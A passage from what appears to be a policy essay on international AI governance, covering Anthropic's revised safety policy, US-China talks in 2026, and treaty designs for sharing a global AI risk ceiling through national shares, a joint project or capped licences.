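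Anthropic's policy of May 2025 contained such a clause. Mengesha welcomes the company's openness about when it would lower its safeguards, but objects that the clause relaxes a commitment without reducing the danger. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for this, since a careful developer that drops out leaves the field to others. But if every leading developer followed the same rule, none would pause while the race was close, which is when it is most dangerous.

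A treaty would need to prohibit such clauses for states, because they would lead all members to breach their limits once one did. It could still compensate a state disadvantaged by a rival's breach with money, chips or access to the violator's market. If the state needed a larger allowance, it could draw on a common reserve, which would keep the total under the ceiling.

### Where governments stand

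In a March 2026 Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues judged that neither leading power could accept an enforceable agreement at the time. The United States had no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China could not accept outside inspectors examining confidential model weights and training methods. Many developing countries cared more about access to AI than about strict rules. Wilkinson and colleagues expected real progress only after a crisis, as with nuclear safety after Chernobyl, and advised governments to draft treaties in advance.

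By July governments had some common ground. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva security institute, finds that governments worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. An American executive order in June asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before release, but it rejected compulsory licensing.

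In late September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A few days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

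An incident channel would help any later agreement, because states could use it to ask about a suspected breach before retaliating. Outside auditors could one day supply evidence for debits. But sharing a list of worries is far from agreeing on a limit to risk, and further still from agreeing how to divide it. Keeping models away from terrorists is also the easy part, since neither power gives up any advantage over the other by doing it. Some Americans would rather not bargain at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) grants that cooperation might be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead.

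### Arrangements that might hold better

Fixed shares become harder to keep to as circumstances change. A state whose AI industry grew tenfold would find its share far more confining than when it signed, and would have good reason to leave the agreement. Periodic renegotiation would give it an alternative to leaving, and might also make a rising power more willing to join, since it could ask for a larger share later. But, as with a future base year, every state would have a reason to build more AI before each round of talks.

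Negotiators could limit the damage by reviewing national shares much less often than technical matters. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to revise limits on training computation every year or even every couple of months, because better methods make the same amount of computing more dangerous. Assessors could adjust the debits that often. Governments might reopen the shares only every ten years, and agree in advance that no state could lose more than, say, a tenth of its share at one review.

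A joint project could hold the whole budget, leaving no national shares to exceed. Scholefield and colleagues list several plans for such a project, two of which would let only an international laboratory train models with more than 10²³ or 10²⁴ calculations. Those thresholds are now very low, since GCSP puts the reference point that governments are settling on at 10²⁶ or slightly more. A joint project would also end the race between its members, as long as none of them ran a secret project.

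The difficulty is that a state leaving the project would have scientists who knew everything learned there, and it could seize any of the project's computers on its territory. Judged by how much the first defector gains, this could be the worst arrangement. Spreading the computers among several countries, with controls that let no member run them alone, would help. But the leading state would still have to hand its most valuable technology to a body it did not control, so this seems the hardest of these plans to get it to sign.

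Another option is to set one safety standard for every frontier system and cap the number of systems. If each system may carry a risk of at most 50 in a million, 20 systems over 20 years would stay within the 0.1% limit. COSPAR's later categories for spacecraft set standards but no cap, so they did not limit the total risk. With a cap, states would divide licences instead of fractions of a percent. If they used the space powers' proportions, the United States and China would get nine licences each and all other states would share two.

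Licences would be easier to police, because inspectors who found a large training run without one would not have to argue about whether its risk was 0.004% or 0.006%. A state could sell a licence without raising the limit on total risk, because the buyer would have to meet the same standard. The weak point is that assessors could pass systems more dangerous than the standard allowed. If those systems were ten times as dangerous, the total risk would be 1% and every state would still appear to have complied. Developers would also make each licensed system as powerful as the standard permitted, and governments would quarrel over when an updated model counted as a new one.

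A cap on the number of systems would probably withstand ordinary cheating better than shares of probability would, and it would require much less of the leading states than a joint project. But it would not make them any more willing to accept nine licences when they wanted ninety. Each would accept nine only if it believed that its rival's tenth system would endanger it more than its own tenth would benefit it.
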